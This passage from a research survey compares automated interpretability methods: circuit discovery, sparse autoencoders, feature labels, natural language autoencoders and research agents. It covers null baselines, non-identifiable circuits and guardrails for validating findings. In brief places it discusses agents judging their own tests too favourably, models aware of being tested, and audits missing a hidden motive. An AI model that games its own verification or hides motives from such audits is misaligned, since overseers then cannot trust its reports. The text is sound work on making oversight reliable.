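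These figures are weak evidence of improvement, because the original label was compared with up to four revisions. If all five labels were equally good, a revised one would come first 80% of the time by chance. Gemini and Claude did about as well as chance, and GPT-4o mini did worse. Comparing only the original and final labels would be more informative. Some revisions were clearly useful, such as one that mentioned informal French where the original label mentioned only technology and troubleshooting. With GPT-4o mini, the loop cost 0.6 cents per latent, about 34 times as much as generating a single label.

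### Finding which features to study

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system can also search for features when the user names only a topic. It runs the subject model on groups of prompts, such as texts in different languages, and uses statistical tests to find features that are more active on one group than on the others. A language model then screens the candidates. For Romance languages, the search returned 2,453 candidates, and the language model kept 18. Across five language families, it kept between 0.2% and 4% of the candidates.

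The team also checked the search against the work of other researchers, who had spent about a day finding four neurons that handle quotation marks in a small model of Python code. The search found two of the four in under two minutes. One of the missing neurons depends on a signal that the search did not measure. The other fires on both single and double quotes, so it did not distinguish the prompt groups, and the search can find only features that separate the groups someone has thought to compare.

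### A system that chooses its own hypotheses

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang et al., 2026) gives agents still more freedom. The user supplies a broad goal, such as improving the safety of language models through interpretability, and the system chooses what to investigate. One agent generates hypotheses using a database of 13,000 studies of AI mechanisms. A second designs and runs experiments, and a third checks the results and repeats the experiments with other methods, datasets or models. A fourth agent, with a separate review by GPT-5.4, decides what to revise.

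In one project, Mechanist studied how models handle false beliefs. A prompt might include James's belief that the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, followed by a question about either where it really is (New Jersey) or where James thinks it is. In Pythia-1B, Mechanist found one attention head that mattered for questions about James's belief and three for questions about the facts.

| Heads set to zero | Accuracy on the belief | Accuracy on the fact |
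|---|---|---|
| Head 4.1 | falls from 0.86 to 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Heads 9.1, 7.5 and 12.1 | rises to 1.00 | falls from 0.78 to 0.21 |

Removing random heads had little effect. Mechanist also found a similar division in another model family, OLMo. Amplifying the relevant heads improved Pythia-1B's answers by a net 8.8%, compared with 3.1% for adding a hint to the prompt.

This is good evidence that these heads matter for the two kinds of question. Mechanist also calls them belief heads in its "theory of belief", but the same ablation results could occur if head 4.1 copied a place name from the prompt and the other three recalled facts. Testing prompts that mention Los Angeles without attributing a belief to anyone could distinguish these explanations.

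Wang and colleagues evaluated Mechanist by giving it the main claims of 16 recent interpretability papers, without the papers or their code, and having it design experiments to test them. Human experts scored its work between 83% and 92% on use of data, experimental design, execution and analysis. Claude Code scored about 9 to 13 percentage points lower. These scores measure how carefully the systems work, but we can learn little from them about how often Mechanist would confirm a false claim, because all the claims came from published papers. That matters more for a system that invents its own hypotheses. The team recommends that people keep setting the goals and the criteria for success.

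### When an agent's own test counts as verification

The second test of head 16.1 in Llama counts as verification, even though the agent designed and ran it. The backup hypothesis predicted a drop in accuracy that HyVE had not yet observed and that might not have occurred. The agent had already rejected one hypothesis about the same head, which shows that a hypothesis could fail its tests.

A passed test supports only the part of a claim that the test could have disproved. HyVE's planned ablation of the "x"-counting head could show that the model needs the head, but not where the head attends. The final explanation puts both claims in one sentence, so a reader might assume that the experiment supported both. Code that never ran provides no evidence for a hypothesis, and neither does an agent's decision to keep the hypothesis only because it had run out of attempts. Khan and colleagues recommend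 leaving failed and incomplete experiments visible so that people can review them.

Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence. Suppose a false hypothesis has a 20% chance of passing a badly designed test. If an agent tries three false hypotheses, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. HyVE is instructed to reject a hypothesis when the result is ambiguous, which reduces this risk. A stronger safeguard would be to repeat the successful experiment on new prompts, with the prediction and the threshold for success fixed in advance. The agent has already written the code, so this would take little extra work.

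Remembered answers inflate an agent's score on published circuits, so the score overstates how well the agent would do on a new one. They don't invalidate an intervention, because the subject model's response doesn't depend on where the hypothesis came from. But in HyVE, the same language model writes the hypothesis, designs the test and judges the result. If it has memorised the answer, it may choose an easy test or interpret an unclear result too favourably. Having a different model or a person judge the result without seeing the hypothesis would guard against a favourable interpretation, but only a review of the test plan would catch an easy test.

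## How the outputs differ and how far each can be trusted before testing

The table compares the eight methods. Their claims concern location (which parts matter), representation (what a unit stands for) or mechanism (what causes what).

| Method | User supplies | Output | Claim | Built-in test | Typical error | Test that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Prompt pairs, metric, threshold | List of edges | Location | Patches each edge during the search | Drops one of two redundant edges | Patching in both directions on new prompts |
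| Edge attribution patching | Prompt pairs, metric, number of edges | Score for every edge | Location | None | Low score for an important edge where the metric is flat | Direct patching, including some low-scoring edges |
| GPT-4's neuron labels | Subject model, texts | Short label | Representation | Simulation score | Describes only the strongest activations | New texts that fit or nearly fit the label, then intervention |
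| Sparse autoencoder | Activations, dictionary size, sparsity | Unnamed directions | Representation | Reconstruction error | Split, absorbed or seed-dependent latents | Removing and activating the latent, retraining with new seeds |
| Labels for latents | SAE, texts | Short label | Representation | Detection or fuzzing score | Too broad for a rare latent | Near-miss texts, many inactive texts, intervention |
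| Attribution graph | One prompt, trained transcoders | Causal graph for one token | Mechanism | Share of influence outside error nodes | The substitute computes the answer differently from the model | Interventions on the real model, with attention free to change |
| Natural language autoencoder | Activation, trained NLA | Paragraphs of text | Representation | Reconstruction error | False details | Steering with an edited explanation, or evidence from outside the activation |
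| Research agent | Component or topic, tools | Written claim and experiment log | Any of the three | Its own interventions | Experiment that could not have refuted the claim | Repeating it on new prompts, with the prediction fixed in advance |

In their standard form, only ACDC and research agents intervene on the subject model while producing a candidate. The other six estimate effects or compare predictions, so they can give a high score to something the model represents but never uses.

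### Scores on different scales

The scores reported for circuits, neuron labels, NLAs and agents measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods. A circuit's faithfulness measures how well it reproduces the model's behaviour, whether or not anyone understands what its parts do. A neuron label's simulation score measures how well the label predicts the neuron's activations. Variance explained measures how well activations can be rebuilt from an NLA's text, which may be false. Only an agent's tag accuracy compares claims with known answers, so researchers can measure it only on circuits they already understand.

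The scores also have different null baselines. An empty circuit has a faithfulness of 0, guessing gives 0.5 on a balanced detection test, and a simple rule gets 0.64 of an agent's tags right without any experiments. Subtracting these baselines would not make the scores comparable, because they would still measure different things.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) offers a way to state those differences. It treats every explanation e as a simplified model that predicts answers to questions about the network. The error of an explanation is

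L(e) = average over questions q of D(true answer to q, answer predicted by e)

This number depends on the questions asked, the kinds of explanation allowed, and how the error D is measured. For a circuit, the question is what the model outputs when everything outside the circuit is disabled, the allowed explanations are subgraphs, and D might be the KL divergence. For a neuron label, the question is how active the neuron is on each token, and the allowed explanations are short phrases. A low error on one question does not imply a low error on the other.

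Scores of the same type can also mislead. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, the source of the experiment with deliberately false summaries, also reports results for an ordinary NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The variance it explained rose from 0.61 after its warm start to 0.70 after reinforcement learning, while the share of its claims that were plausible given the text fell from 21% to 7.6%. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 explained only 0.61 of the variance, but its claims were true far more often. The comparison between the two NLAs is rough because their subject models and judges differed, but the fall in plausibility during training was measured within a single NLA.

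Circuit scores depend just as heavily on the details. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* scored the same circuits in two ways, keeping either only the selected edges or every outgoing edge of each component with at least one selected outgoing edge. Keeping the extra edges raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The paper also compared EAP-IG, which performed best on average on the shared circuit benchmark, with ACDC on a task of copying random words. EAP-IG's circuits recovered only 2–15% of the larger models' accuracy, compared with 79–99% for ACDC circuits of the same size. EAP-IG had selected the highest-scoring edges, which do not always connect into a working circuit.

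### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. Some locations in its brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses "dead salmon" for any case in which an analysis returns an explanation of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. Its simplest example is a BERT language model with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the model and looked for correlations between its activations and whether each review was positive. Several correlations passed the usual significance threshold of p < 0.05. A standard correction for multiple tests should remove them,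 but it would not help where an effect is well above chance and no larger than in a random network. One example from the methods in the table is high label scores on random transformers.

The paper proposes comparing each result with the same analysis of B randomised networks. If k of them score at least as high as the trained network, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If three of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to get p below 0.05, but only if none of them matches.

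For linear probes, this test used 100 random networks each time. Probes for sentiment did better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random versions. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. A third experiment used the activations of Pythia-160M to predict the coordinates of places. The token embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and they still explained about 38% after passing through random layers. The trained model's final layers explained clearly more.

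BERT may still encode sentiment despite these results, since words like "awful" already carry much of the information. The comparison isolates what training added, which is what claims about learned mechanisms are usually about.

Randomising can take little compute, because a researcher can rotate the activations at random, reset one block of the network or shuffle the labels without retraining the subject model. It takes more compute for SAEs, transcoders and NLAs, because someone has to train a new one on the randomised model. If a label scores higher in the trained model than in randomised ones, the score depends on something the model learned, but the label may still be wrong.

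More broadly, the paper recommends that researchers treat each finding as a statistical estimate and state what they measured, how uncertain it is, which null hypotheses they ruled out, and which rival explanations remain. It exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. The exemption covers the methods in the table while they are producing candidates, but not a paper that presents one of those candidates as a result.

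### Several explanations for one network

More data reduces statistical noise, but it doesn't help if several incompatible explanations fit the network equally well. Statisticians call such a problem *non-identifiable*.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that fit networks small enough to check every possible one. In a network that computed XOR (1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1), they found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations of the logic its parts carry out, giving more than 45,000 pairs of circuit and interpretation. They also started from an algorithm and looked for places where the network could be implementing it, and found 159 perfect matches. The numbers grew with the size of the network.

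*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example, an OR gate like the one where ACDC lost an edge. Two units, A and B, each copy the input X, so the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the output. Preferring small circuits rules out {A, B} but leaves {A} and {B} tied.

A different experiment distinguishes the candidates. If we set X to 0 and force A to 1, the network outputs 1. The circuit {B} does not include A, so it wrongly predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out {A} in the same way. Only {A, B} predicts every result. Choosing the smallest circuit would have given the wrong answer here, and finding the right one took an intervention that ordinary faithfulness tests do not include. In a large model, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates.

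*All Circuits Lead to Rome* searched GPT-2 for alternative circuits for the same task by penalising the reuse of edges from circuits it had already found. For indirect object identification (IOI), it found one circuit with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289. Both gave the right name 100% of the time, but they shared only 96 edges. Two random sets of edges of these sizes would share about 46. The paper also found a circuit with three edges, none of which was indispensable, since the search still found good circuits without it.

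This is strong evidence against calling any one of them "the" IOI circuit, but it is less clear that GPT-2 normally uses both. The experiments set all other edges to zero, which is far from normal operation. Removing the first circuit from the full model reduced accuracy to 46%, about chance, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's edges remained. So the second circuit does not simply take over when the first is removed. The search may have assembled subnetworks that can do the task in isolation, whether or not the intact model works that way.

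*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* suggests that circuits with different edges can reflect the same mechanism. It ran ACDC on the copying task three times for each of four word-frequency bands and a mixed control, in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. The circuits for rare and common words had different edges, as if the model handled them separately. But circuits from one band worked on the others, and in all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The paper calls the apparent difference *phantom specialization*.

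A control experiment supports this reading. The same analysis did detect the difference in small transformers trained to follow two different rules depending on a cue. The main test could still have missed advantages smaller than about one to three percentage points, and it did not cover differences between token positions or between features inside a component. Repeating a search also takes a lot of compute, since the whole set took about 736 GPU-hours, or roughly ten per circuit.

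The copying circuits shared a core, so a researcher could repeat the search and keep the edges that recur. That would not work for the two IOI circuits, which share almost nothing.

Whether an explanation needs to be unique depends on its purpose. Méloux and colleagues describe the pragmatic option of accepting any explanation that predicts the model's behaviour or lets people control it. A researcher who wants to know how the model really works needs stricter criteria. The claim that a set of edges is enough to do the task remains true if other sets are enough too, but the claim that the model uses that set to do the task might be false.

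### How many wrong candidates survive a test

Even if each candidate is either true or false, one that passes a test may still be unreliable. As an invented example, suppose a method proposes 10,000 candidates, of which 20% are true, and a test passes 80% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones.

| | True | False | Share that is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 2,000 | 8,000 | 80% |
| Passed one test | 1,600 | 800 | 33% |
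| Passed a second, independent test | 1,280 | 80 | 6% |

The test rejects 90% of false candidates, yet a third of the candidates that pass are false because so many were false to begin with. Labels for rare latents are imprecise for the same reason. If only 5% of candidates were true, 70% of those that pass this test would be false, compared with 11% if half were true. Nobody knows this base rate for most methods, but two measurements exist for NLA claims about the input text. At the 7.6% from the small Qwen experiment, 60% of the claims that pass would be false, and at the 24% that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured for claims about details, 28% would be.

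Researchers can estimate how often a test passes true claims by running it on circuits whose workings are known, and how often it passes false ones by running it on randomised networks or deliberately wrong labels. Few papers report both rates, and without them a pass is hard to interpret.

The second test in the table helps so much only because its errors are independent of the first test's errors. Suppose instead that both tests tend to miss the same false candidates, so that the second passes 90% of those that survived the first. Then 1,280 true and 720 false candidates remain, and 36% of the list is wrong. The extra test makes the list slightly worse because it discards a larger share of the true candidates than of the false ones.

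### Checks with different blind spots

A useful check should therefore fail for different reasons from the method that proposed the candidate. The table gives some possible pairings.

| Candidate | Check | Error it can catch | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-scoring edge from EAP | Patch the edge directly | Misleading slope | Whether the edge matters on other kinds of prompt |
| Label for a latent | Second explainer, same texts | Misreading by the first explainer | Patterns missing from those texts |
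| Label for a latent | Amplify the latent | Wrong idea of its effect | What normally activates it |
| SAE latent for a concept | NLA explanation of the same activation | Quirk of one dictionary | Whether later layers use the information |
| NLA claim about an intermediate step | Attribution graph | Step that the verbalizer made up | Steps hidden in attention or error nodes |
| NLA lead about training | Search of the training data | Story with no basis in the data | Whether the data caused the behaviour |
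| Agent's explanation | Repeat its experiment on new prompts | Lucky result | Whether the experiment could have refuted the claim |

Using a second explainer is the weakest of these checks. If both explainers are given only the strongest activations, they can agree on a label that fits only a small part of what the unit responds to. ACDC and EAP similarly depend on the same prompt pairs, so neither can reveal a component that does the same thing on both prompts in a pair. SAEs and NLAs are both trained to reconstruct activations. Agreement between them is decent evidence that the information is present, but no evidence that the model uses it.

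The search of the training data is the most independent check, because it doesn't involve activations. In the case studies by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, it supported the lead about replies in Russian, while an attribution graph supported the lead about a misreported calculation. Lindsey and colleagues tested attribution graphs by intervening in the original model, to see whether what the graphs showed in the substitute model also held there.

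*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) combined several methods on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Activation patching identified the same name mover heads that Wang and colleagues had found. An SAE trained on activations near the output produced latents that fired much more strongly when a particular name was the right answer. By the usual standards, these latents were excellent candidates for the model's representation of the answer.

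Interventions suggested that such latents had a more modest effect. Removing them lowered the logit difference by about 0.7, from an average of 3.73, and mainly affected the matching name. Even with fifteen removed at once, the model was correct on 98% of prompts. These latents accounted for only 31% of the variance in the activations, while the full SAE explained 99.7%, so the model still had plenty of other information to use.

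Latents that were more selective for their name tended to have less effect on the output, with a correlation of −0.56. A researcher who tested the most selective latents first would therefore have started with some of the least important. When Munigety reworded the prompts, the main name mover head kept nearly all its effect. The latents fired as before but lost much of their effect, so checking only their activations would have missed the change. This was a small, one-person study of a single task and 16 names, and the correlation is imprecise. Still, it shows how patching and ablation can correct conclusions drawn from an SAE alone.

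### Leads and findings

Barez and colleagues want a formal distinction between automated hypotheses, which they call "weak evidence that requires validation", and findings that have passed human or causal checks. They worry that mistakes will be correlated, since a single explainer model can repeat the same mistake across millions of features, while different people tend to make different ones. People may also trust a report too much because it is polished. And if developers use automated interpretability to improve the models that later do the interpreting, errors could reinforce themselves.

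They propose five layers of guardrails:

1. Experts review a random sample of explanations, such as 5%, without knowing which ones the automated checks have flagged.
2. The pipeline repeats its explanations with different settings or explainer models, and tests some of them by intervention.
3. Auditors plant features designed to mislead the pipeline, and check whether they succeed.
4. The pipeline reports calibrated confidence, along with error rates measured on features with known explanations.
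5. Regulators keep hypotheses and validated findings apart, and review earlier analyses when the subject model or the pipeline changes.

Sampling can measure an error rate well but is a poor way to find the individual errors. In the invented example, a 5% sample of the 2,400 survivors contains 120 candidates, about 40 of them false. That would estimate the error rate to within about eight percentage points but leave some 760 false candidates undetected. The second layer will also miss any mistake that all the explainers share, unless the interventions happen to catch it. The survey is also not entirely consistent, since it states, when describing the standard labelling pipeline, that a high simulation score "confirms the hypothesis".

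Other researchers accept that candidates are unreliable but worry less about it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that the disappointing results for SAEs come from tasks where the concept is known in advance. In one study, classifiers built on SAE latents did no better than ordinary ones across 113 tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players. They think SAEs are more useful when the concept is unknown and has to be found, as in a search for what makes people click on a headline.

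A low success rate can be acceptable when candidates are quick to generate. As a rough example, again with invented numbers, suppose a thorough test takes one day and makes no mistakes. If 20% of automated candidates are true, a researcher needs five days on average for each true finding, or a day and a half if they test only candidates that pass the first filter in the table. Someone who needs ten days to think of each hypothesis and is right half the time would need 22 days.

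Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposes judging methods by their results on measurable safety-related tasks rather than by how completely they explain a model. By that standard, a method must produce true findings and beat simpler alternatives. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model's awareness of being tested, where simple steering worked better than complex methods. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shares this practical outlook but warns that a test of usefulness also needs a null baseline, since a method can appear to help by chance.

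The argument that imperfect leads are good enough depends on thorough testing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct test of whether a model believes it is being evaluated, because nobody can observe the belief. For claims like this, a high error rate wastes days of work and may also leave some errors undetected.

The argument also applies only to finding true candidates. In the invented example, the first test rejected 400 of the 2,000 true candidates, and the method may never have proposed others. These misses hardly matter to a researcher who wants a few good leads, but they could lead an auditor to conclude that a model has no hidden motive when it has one.
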